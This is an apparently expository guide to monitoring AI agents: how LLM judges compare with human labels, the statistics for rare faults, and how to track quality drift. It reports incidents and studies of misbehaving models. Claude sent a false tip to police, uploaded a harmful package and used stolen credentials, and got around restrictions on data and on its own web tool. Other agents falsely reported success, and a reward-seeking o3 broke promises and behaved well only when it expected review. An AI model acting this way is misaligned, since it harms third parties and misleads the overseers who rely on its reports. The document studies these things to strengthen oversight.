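The Compressor processes the full trajectory, and the Reader then processes it again along with the summary. Despite its name, the method does not shorten the record, so a run that is too long for the model remains too long. The summary is also a set of numbers that a person cannot read. If the system flags the branch run, the person reviewing it gets a probability but no pointer to steps 4, 5 and 30.

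### Facts for code, permission for a judge

Ordinary code can provide such a pointer for some kinds of harm. In the backup example, a script could record that the agent copied twelve branches to a folder, deleted the same branches from the server and later emptied that folder. This requires matching names and file paths, which a script does as reliably over 3,000 steps as over 30. But the script cannot determine whether the user's condition about a backup still applied, or whether the user had since said that the copies could be deleted. An LLM judge can decide both questions, and needs only the relevant messages and the three steps.

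Code that checks a trajectory also has to separate the actions an agent proposed from those it carried out. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as unsafe if the agent executed at least one action that breaks a safety rule. It excludes actions that a gate blocked, and separately counts the runs in which the agent completed the harmful task.

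The number of runs that contain a violation can be much higher than the number that complete the harmful task. The researchers gave agents harmful requests with and without "skills", which are reusable instructions for legitimate work such as uploading files. Of 151 runs that were free of violations without the skills, 50 contained one when the agent had them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never finished the harmful task, so a script that checked only the final result would have passed them. On LPS-Bench, a set of computer tasks, an action gate reduced completed harm from 55.4% of runs to 3.1%, but 20.0% of runs still contained a violation.

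Code can also reduce how much a judge has to read. In a test on real websites, a script could list every form the agent submitted. A judge could then review only those submissions and decide whether the content was false or the site was sensitive. The script must cover every way the agent can send information, because the judge won't see any submission the script misses.

### What delay costs

The delay that matters is the time between the harmful action and someone's response. It includes the wait for the next review, the review itself and the time a person takes to act on the alert.

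Detecting harm sooner takes more computation, because a monitor that judges the whole trajectory has to process it again as it grows. For a run of 1,000 steps with 500 tokens each, one review at the end processes 500,000 tokens. A review after every 50 steps processes about 5.3 million in total, and a review after every step about 250 million. For n steps of ℓ tokens and a review every k steps, the total is roughly ℓn²/(2k), so halving the interval roughly doubles it. Storing intermediate results can reduce the computation, but frequent review still makes most sense when early detection allows someone to undo the damage.

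A person can usually restore a deleted branch from the server's records within minutes, but publishing is harder to reverse. OpenAI promptly closed a GitHub submission that its model had made without authorisation, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record attempts cited the method. The disclosure helped those entrants. If the model had published a password or a customer's data instead, closing the page would have been just as ineffective.

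Harm can spread to other organisations within an hour. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude had uploaded a harmful software package during a security test. The package was available for about an hour, during which 15 real systems installed it and Claude obtained and used one company's credentials. Removing the package would not have made those credentials safe again. None of the organisations affected by this and similar incidents had noticed anything before Anthropic told them, so a developer cannot rely on victims to report the harm.

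If the harm is found only after weeks, the server may have erased the deleted branches and colleagues may have redone the lost work. A recurring fault also does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If an agent destroys two branches a day, a daily review limits the loss to about two, while an 81-day delay allows 162.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every agency involved.

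Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time. The police learned of this from Anthropic on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Fortune does not say when Anthropic found the submission, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to slow detection and how much to slow reporting.

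The tip did little harm because the website's records had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's review played no part in that. If investigators had followed up the tip, a correction in October would have come too late to save them the time they had spent on it.

Late review still lets a company warn people who do not know that an agent has affected them, and it can reveal earlier cases of a newly discovered fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes from test environments. The monitors found no model that had broken out of the company's own isolation software to reach outside systems, but they found several configuration errors that models had made use of.

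No later review could have stopped the false tip, because the form reached the police website as soon as Claude submitted it. Anthropic has since added a classifier to catch similar behaviour in future tests. It blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

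## How accurate the LLM judges are

An LLM judge can be reliable on one kind of fault and nearly useless on another. Developers therefore need to compare its judgments with people's on the task it will review, and account for its errors when reporting results.

### Comparing a judge with people

To validate a judge, people label a random sample of runs without seeing its verdicts. Suppose they read 200 branch-cleaning runs and find that 20 final reports misstate the deletions. The judge reviews the same runs:

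| | People found a false report | People found an accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 12 | 13 |
| Judge passed it | 8 | 167 |

The judge agrees with the people on 179 of 200 runs, or 89.5%. But a judge that passed every run would agree on 180. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people had each flagged the same number of runs at random. The people flagged 10% of the runs and the judge 12.5%, so

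pₑ = 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 0.80

κ = (0.895 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A judge that passed every run would score 0. By a common convention, values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as moderate agreement and higher values as substantial.

Kappa does not distinguish missed faults from false alarms. This judge has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of about 7%. Subtracting the second from the first gives Youden's J, here 0.53. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad runs equally often. Unlike kappa, it stays the same when faults become rarer, as long as recall and the false positive rate do not change. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a measure based on J for evaluating judges.

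Raw judge scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that compare systems by their judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement with people was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

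### Separate error rates for each fault

A judge's error rates also need to be measured separately for each type of fault. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labeled 1,302 runs by web agents, recording whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. These three questions correspond roughly to helpfulness, safety and efficiency. The table shows how one judge, GPT-4o mini, did on them.

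| What the judge looked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Side effects | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Repetition | 78.6% | 46.4% |

The judge had a recall of 70.8% for side effects. The published rates imply that about 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects, and that the judge flagged about 700 runs to catch 51 of them. A flagged run was therefore barely more likely to contain a side effect (7.2%) than a run picked at random (6.5%).

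None of the 12 LLM judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, though larger judges were better at recognising success. About 30% of the runs that the most precise one marked as successful had failed. The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, a user asked the agent to buy cereal, and the agent stopped after adding it to the cart, but the judge described the cereal as purchased.

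The experts' labels are not perfect either. A second expert labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of them, so some of a judge's apparent errors may come from uncertainty about the right answer.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave judges the harder task of finding every error in a run and naming its type and location. Four annotators had marked 841 errors in 148 records of research and programming tasks, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each record. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research tasks and 5% on the programming tasks when both the type and the location had to be right. The programming records were too long for three of the eight models to take as input.

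The judges' scores also varied widely by type of fault. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 at recognising that an agent had drifted from its goal. Nearly every model scored zero at recognising that an agent had lost track of earlier information or instructions.

Judges have since become much better at locating errors. Given worked examples, Jia and colleagues' specialised judges found the exact step for 86% of errors. False alarms remain a problem, as they were for GPT-5.4 on ATBench.

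### AgentJudgeBench

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed recent test of LLM judges. It contains 3,808 synthetic workflows from 15 areas of business, each with a request, 8 to 19 available tools and a correct sequence of two to five calls. The researchers rewrote each request at three levels of difficulty, making it vaguer without changing the correct answer. Five models proposed tool calls, and six judges scored them.

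The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four things: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and whether they covered the whole request. A program scored the same four things by comparing the calls with the correct sequence. A judge's accuracy is its average closeness to the program:

closeness = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

Verma and colleagues report that all six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model to the largest commercial ones, were between 77% and 82% accurate on hard requests without a reference answer. They conclude that the difficulty of the task limits accuracy in a way that a bigger judge cannot overcome.

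The published scores suggest another explanation. A judge that gave every call full marks would have a closeness equal to the average score of those calls. The table compares this hypothetical judge with the real ones on hard requests.

| Model that proposed the calls | Average of six judges | Full marks for everything (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4% | 80.0% |
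| GPT-5.4 | 79.5% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.6% | 65.5% |

For the first two models, the judges did hardly better than if they had approved every plan. This was partly because their instructions told them to give full marks by default when there was no reference. Changing the default to 0.5 raised closeness by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models but by at most one point for the other three. The limit applied to every judge, but 80% closeness does not mean that a judge can identify 80% of faulty plans.

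A reference answer helped some judges and harmed others. On average it lowered closeness by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, an agent had to work out whether a cloud bill would exceed its budget, and its plan used a predicted trend that no earlier step had calculated. Gemini identified the missing input when it had no reference, but when given one it awarded full marks for the order of the calls on the grounds that the calls didn't depend on each other.

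Verma and colleagues then replaced the reference with one from an unrelated task. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's closeness was the same as with the correct reference. Merely having a reference therefore seems to have changed how Gemini scored, so developers should test a judge with and without one.

The program is an imperfect standard. It penalises an agent for swapping two independent calls, even though their order makes no difference. In a check of 120 hard requests, a person agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores. The judges' closeness to the person's verdicts was between 68% and 79%, even with the reference. QwQ-32B, the judge that best matched the program, ranked fourth when measured against the person's verdicts.

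### When faults are rare

Suppose a judge with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate reviews 10,000 trajectories, of which 2% are bad. It flags 160 of the 200 bad trajectories and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so only about 25% of its 650 flags are correct.

The share of flagged runs is also a poor estimate of how often the agent fails. The judge flags 6.5% of runs, more than three times the true 2%. If θ is the true share of bad runs, f the flagged share, r the recall and p the false positive rate, then

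f = rθ + p(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (f − p)/(r − p) = (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In practice, a developer has to estimate r and p from a labelled sample. The table shows what happens when those estimates are slightly wrong but the judge still flags 6.5% of runs.

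| Recall used | False positive rate used | Estimated share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 7% | −0.7% |

A one-point error in the false positive rate changes the estimated share of bad runs by more than half, while a ten-point error in the recall hardly changes it. This is because 98% of the runs are good, so most flags are false alarms. The true share can't be negative, so an estimate below zero means that the false positive rate is wrong or too uncertain.

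When faults are rare, most of the runs labelled to estimate a judge's error rates should be good ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good runs and ten faulty ones, then using the first estimates to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by r − p (Youden's J), and a small J magnifies every error. The judge's error rates must also apply to the agent under review. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one judge to grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the better one appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

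### Combining judge scores with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine predictions. The human labels provide the estimate, and the judge's scores adjust it for luck in which runs the people happened to label:

estimate = Y + λ(F − F′)

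Y is the share of runs in the labelled sample that people judged bad. F′ is the share the judge flagged in that sample, and F is the share it flagged in the much larger unlabelled set. The weight λ determines how much the judge's flags affect the estimate.

Suppose people label 1,000 random runs and find 2.2% bad. The judge flags 7.0% of those 1,000 runs but only 6.5% of 10,000 others, which suggests the labelled sample contained slightly more suspicious runs than usual. The original method sets λ to 1 and estimates the rate of bad runs as 2.2 + (6.5 − 7.0) = 1.7%.

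A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore sets the judge's weight, λ, from the data. A weight of zero leaves only the human labels, and a better judge gets a higher weight. In this example, the best weight is about 0.22, and the estimate becomes 2.2 − 0.11 ≈ 2.1%.

The next table gives the approximate 95% margins of error for these methods, calculated from their standard variance formulas. In each case, people label 1,000 random runs, and the same judge (80% recall, 5% false positives) reviews 10,000 other runs.

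| Method | 2% of runs are bad | 50% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| Correction formula | ±2.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.5 points | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.8 points | ±2.1 points |

The judge is worth having when half the runs are bad. When only 2% are bad, the correction formula gives an estimate less than half as precise as one that ignores the judge, and even the best method gains only a tenth of a point. Arawjo reaches a similar conclusion with a rule of thumb based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's labels. Under this rule, a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is above 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in this example has a ρ² of 0.58 when half the runs are bad, but 0.18 when 2% are.

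A judge with such a low ρ² can still help find bad runs. Reading its 650 flags would uncover 160 bad runs, while reading 650 random runs would uncover about 13. But an estimate of how often a rare fault occurs depends mostly on people's labels on a random sample.

The labelled runs have to be a random sample. Labels for runs that the judge escalated are easy to get, because people have already read those runs, but they measure the judge's precision and not how many bad runs it missed. Prediction-powered inference also becomes biased if faults are more or less common in the labelled runs than in the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label, although some newer ones relax this assumption.

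Small samples of human labels also call for caution. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models with 5% of the items labelled. On two of the benchmarks, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 89% of the time.

### Biases and the usual remedies

Arawjo lists several known biases of LLM judges, including preferences for longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own output. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures a judge's sensitivity to a bias by adding an irrelevant feature to an answer and calculating the share of correct verdicts that change. For example, suppose a judge correctly picks the better of two answers in 80 of 100 pairs. If making the worse answer sound more confident reverses 12 of those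 80 verdicts, the judge's sensitivity to confidence bias is 15%.

Evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed for agent tasks. In AgentJudgeBench, GPT-5.4 overrated the order of its own tool calls by 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with at most 0.01 for other models' calls, but it did not favour itself overall. In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o judge overestimated the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL more than that of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks that Lù and colleagues report. Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove the other biases.

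Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a developer counts only runs that both judges flag, and each judge has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If their errors were independent, both would flag 128 of the 200 bad runs and about 25 of the 9,800 good ones, so precision would rise from 25% to 84%. But if the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct flags, precision would be only 37%.

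LLM judges share many of their errors. In AgentJudgeBench, combining all six judges gave a closeness of 79.5% on hard requests without a reference, compared with 79.8% for the best single judge. The judges agreed with each other on 92.6% of scores without the reference and 79.1% with it, mainly because they gave full marks so often when they had no reference. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Arawjo gives an example in which researchers combine several judges, validate them against two human raters and still get a highly statistically significant result that is false.

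Taking several votes from one judge reduces only random errors. If a judge has an independent 20% chance of error each time it reads a run, a majority of three votes is wrong about 10% of the time. Voting could help with a judge like Claude Code's permission checker, whose verdicts on the same actions varied from one round to the next. It would not help with the cereal order if the judge mistook the cart for a purchase every time.

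More reasoning had little effect in AgentJudgeBench, where it changed QwQ-32B's closeness by at most 0.3 points. It helped slightly in TRAIL, where o3's score for identifying error types rose from 0.26 to 0.30 when its reasoning effort went from low to high. Reasoning may help more with finding errors in a long record than with checking two to five calls.

Asking the judge specific questions had a larger effect. With one pair of judge and agent models, a structured rubric that scored each criterion separately raised closeness by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form assessment when the judge had the reference. With another pair, the rubric raised closeness by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones.

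Yes-or-no questions also avoid the half mark, which appeared in at least 94% of the disagreements between judges in AgentJudgeBench. But converting the scores to pass or fail changed the ranking of the judges almost completely, so a developer should validate a judge on the scale it will use.

Lù and colleagues asked their judge and the experts the same three yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4o, the judge had an F1 score of 75.9, compared with 69.7 for an earlier design using the same model. The two designs also received different descriptions of the web page, so the questions may not explain the whole gain.

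A rubric can also require evidence by asking which tool result proves that the agent applied the filter, instead of just asking whether it did. Ordinary code can then confirm that the cited step exists and contains the quoted text. In the filter example, the judge could have cited only the agent's own claim. Neither benchmark tested this requirement separately, so how much it would help is unknown.

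### Training or selecting an agent on judge scores

A judge's errors matter more once developers use its scores to choose or train an agent. Choosing the agent with the highest score favours whichever one the judge overrates most. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the GPT-4o judge gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a success rate of 52.6% and the GPT-4o agent 50.0%, while the experts gave them 33.3% and 42.3%. A developer who relied on the judge would have picked the Qwen2.5-VL agent, which the experts rated lower.

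Training can repeat this selection many times. If developers train an agent on runs that a judge marked as successful, and 30% of those runs actually failed, the agent learns to imitate those failures. Reinforcement learning strengthens this effect by rewarding whatever the judge scores highly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, or playing down problems. Similarly, an agent could learn to report nine deletions instead of twelve if the judge gave higher scores to reports of less drastic changes.

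Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigated whether training teaches a model to follow its grader even against the wishes of its developers. This is hard to observe directly, because the two usually want the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict in July 2026:

1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.
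2. They made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish without it.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

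| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Its rate of broken promises was already near 87% before it learned from the documents, so they did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promises, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished.

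The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. Later versions sided more often with the grader against users or developers, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, the experiment covers only one training run, and safety training might change the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) also tests the method on three models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

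Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor of a deployed model as a grader. A model that has learned to satisfy graders may therefore behave well when it expects a judge to review the run. In that case, a good score doesn't show how the model will behave when it expects no review.

Training can also invalidate the correction for rare faults. Suppose an agent still fails in 2% of runs, but has learned to hide its failures so well that the judge's recall drops from 80% to 40%. The judge now flags

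0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.7%

With the old error rates, the corrected estimate is (0.057 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 0.9%. The agent appears to have halved its failures, but it has only become better at concealing them. To detect this, people need to label a new random sample after each round of training, as they should whenever the judge changes. Developers should keep those labels out of the training data.

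## Monitoring response quality over time

Comparing runs from different weeks can reveal a decline too slow or too slight to notice in any one run. It can also reveal that one kind of fault makes up a growing share of the total, even as the total falls. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became rarer per message, but in a growing share of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction or misreported its own work. The trend in misreporting is less certain, because it was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line tools alone.

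### From a sample to a diagnosis

A company that monitors an agent might repeat these steps every week:

1. Draw a random sample of finished runs, and a second sample of runs that look suspicious, for example because the user asked for the same thing twice.
2. Grade each response against a rubric for helpfulness.
3. Calculate the share of acceptable responses for each type of task.
4. Alert an engineer if a share has fallen by more than chance would explain.
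5. Find out what changed.

The rubric can be short, covering whether the agent did what the user asked, whether it accurately reported what it did, and whether anything the user needs is missing. The grader needs the tool calls as well as the response to check the report.

The suspicious runs help engineers find faults, but adding them to the random sample would distort the score. Suppose 5% of all runs contain a repeated request. Graders read 500 of these and find 40% of the responses unacceptable, then read 500 of the other runs and find 8% unacceptable. Pooling the two samples gives a failure rate of 24%, but weighting each by its share of all runs gives 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 8% = 9.6%.

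An agent's overall score can fall because the mix of requests has changed, even if the agent has not. Suppose an agent responds acceptably to 95% of coding requests and 80% of spreadsheet requests. If a third of all requests are for spreadsheets and the rest are for coding, 90% of its responses are acceptable. If spreadsheet requests grow to 53% of the total, that figure drops to 87%.

An overall score can also hide a serious fault. If the score on a task type that makes up 5% of requests falls from 90% to 60%, the overall score falls by only 1.5 points. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while a monitor that tested each topic separately could detect it with the same sampling rates.

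A fixed set of test tasks also becomes less useful as users' requests change. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a way to measure this change when engineers aren't allowed to read users' messages. Software inside a protected environment records only properties of each request, such as its length and a classifier's labels, and the company compares these with the same properties of its test tasks.

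After an alert, an engineer can first check whether the judge or the mix of requests changed, then look at what the company deployed just before quality fell. The cause may not be a logged deployment. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an agent that conducts job interviews by video and found that its quality also changed between the company's three logged deployments. Unlogged settings could be responsible, as could changes a supplier made to a model without renaming it. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, this unexplained movement makes an old score uncertain by as much as the largest change seen around any deployment. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few abrupt changes.

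### Signals from users

Graded samples can be combined with traces that users leave anyway. Each has its own bias.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores | Faults that the user did not notice | Judges tend to approve, and miss much of what users dislike |
| Ratings | Whether the user liked the response | Few users rate, and they may reward agreeable answers |
| Repeated or rephrased requests | That the first response did not satisfy | Users also rephrase when they change their minds |
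| Corrections | What exactly went wrong | Users who fix the problem silently leave no trace |
| Abandoned sessions | That the user gave up | Satisfied users leave too |
| Later reversal of the work | Faults that appeared in use | It comes late, and only if somebody notices the fault |

Users rarely give explicit ratings. In 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese AI assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 clicks on the dislike button and 15,110 cases in which a user repeated or rephrased a request. With so few dislikes, even a rise from 65 to 80 could easily be due to chance.

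Users also rate some kinds of response more favourably than others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, reports that users often waited for the final answer instead of giving a clarifying question a thumbs-up. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. In the branch example, asking what "old" means would be the best first response, but it would probably get few thumbs-up.

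Corrections are far more common, at least in programming. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers for *SWE-chat*. Users pushed back against the agent in 45.7% of turns, yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Correcting the agent seems to be a normal part of working with it, so a change in the correction rate is more informative than the rate itself.

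Software can use a user's next message to classify whether they were satisfied with the response, but many messages are ambiguous. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for classifying developers' prompts. A developer who says thanks or moves smoothly to the next step is labelled satisfied, and one who writes "No, that's wrong" is labelled unsatisfied. If the developer only pastes in a new error message, the label is "cannot judge", which avoids guessing between the other two.

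User corrections can contain information that an LLM judge lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers, once with a user's correction and once without. They selected cases in which only the revision with the correction fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. When the researchers had planted the errors and a strong model wrote the revisions, the judge chose the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time. In real conversations, it did so 34% of the time. The 34% figure is less reliable because the automated labels of which answers were fixed agreed poorly with a person's labels (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The judge could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases include ties as well as preferences for the faulty answer.

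Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked 26 models to predict users' reactions to responses. The best general model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89.1% of the responses users liked but only 61.5% of those they disliked. All 26 models were biased towards predicting approval. Many of the disliked responses were long-winded or tactless but contained no factual errors.

Abandoned sessions are hard to interpret and can easily go unrecorded. Baumann and colleagues report an average success score of 73.2 for recorded sessions. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions had failed and gone unrecorded, the true average would be 58.6. A monitor that grades only completed runs also misses abandoned sessions, and its score could even rise if more users gave up early.

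### Work that people later reverse

Programmers record which changes they undo, so reversals can be used to measure quality without ratings or a judge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the study AI tools had written about 90% of them. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

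The share of pull requests that are reversals can fall even when the number of reversals rises. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals. The share of reversals therefore fell by about 22%, but people had more reversals to deal with.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person dropped from about 39% to 21%. Less careful review could increase reversals by letting through more faulty code, but it could also reduce them because fewer people notice faults worth reversing. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reversals misses many defects and outages, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

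Recently merged code has also had less time to be reversed, so the latest figures look better than they should. Counting only reversals within, say, 30 days of merging makes months comparable, but delays each month's result by 30 days.

A broader measure is how long code survives before anyone changes it, though the result can depend on how researchers count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. Allowing for the similarity of lines within a project reduced this to 3 of 22, no more than chance would produce. For code from agents that developers supervised more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, these choices changed the size of the difference but hardly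 ever its direction. A company should therefore define a reversal before looking at the trend.

### How many responses to grade

Suppose 90% of an agent's responses are normally acceptable, and the company wants to notice a fall to 87%. It grades n responses from each of two periods and compares the shares. A standard formula gives the n needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power of the test), if the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none:

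n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.87, this is

n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131)/0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The number depends mostly on the size of the fall:

| Acceptable responses fall from 90% to | Responses to grade in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% | 200 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 87% | 1,770 |
| 89% | 14,700 |

These numbers assume a perfect grader. A judge with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 12.5% of responses before the fall and 14.75% after it, so the three-point fall would appear as 2.25 points. Detecting it would take about 3,650 responses per period, plus the human labels needed to correct for the judge's errors.

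They also assume that the responses are independent, but responses from the same user tend to be similar in quality. If each user contributes m responses with correlation ρ, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With five responses per user and a correlation of 0.2, the required sample grows from 1,770 to about 3,190. Sampling one response per user avoids the problem but gives heavy users less weight.

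Detecting a change in one task type requires a large sample of that type. If spreadsheets make up 5% of requests, a random sample of 1,770 requests contains about 89 spreadsheet tasks, which is enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 74% but not a smaller one. A company that cares about spreadsheets can sample those requests more heavily and weight the results afterward.

### Checking every day

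A company that waits a month for its sample may serve bad responses for a month. Testing the results every day would find a decline sooner, but it also gives chance more opportunities. If nothing changes for 30 days and an engineer tests each day's responses separately at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If an engineer keeps looking and stops when the result seems bad, the sample size depends on the data and the interval is no longer valid. Li tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary test on the most recent results each time a new one arrives. It raised false alarms in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

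Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that at least 90% of responses are still acceptable. It starts with a stake of 1. After each graded response, it multiplies the stake by

- 0.13/0.10 = 1.3 if the response is unacceptable,
- 0.87/0.90 ≈ 0.967 if the response is acceptable.

Each factor is the probability of the result if the true share is 87%, divided by its probability if the share is 90%. If the true share is still 90%, the average factor is 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.90 × 0.967 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of the stake ever reaching 20 to 1/20, or 5%, however often the engineer looks, so the alarm is set to go off at 20.

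If 10 of the first 100 responses are unacceptable, the stake is about 0.65. With 13 it would be 1.6, and with 20 it would be 12.6, close to an alarm. The alarm would take about 650 responses on average if quality had fallen to 87%, and about 120 if it had fallen to 80%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1,770, because here the company already knows that 90% is normal and does not have to estimate it from a second sample.

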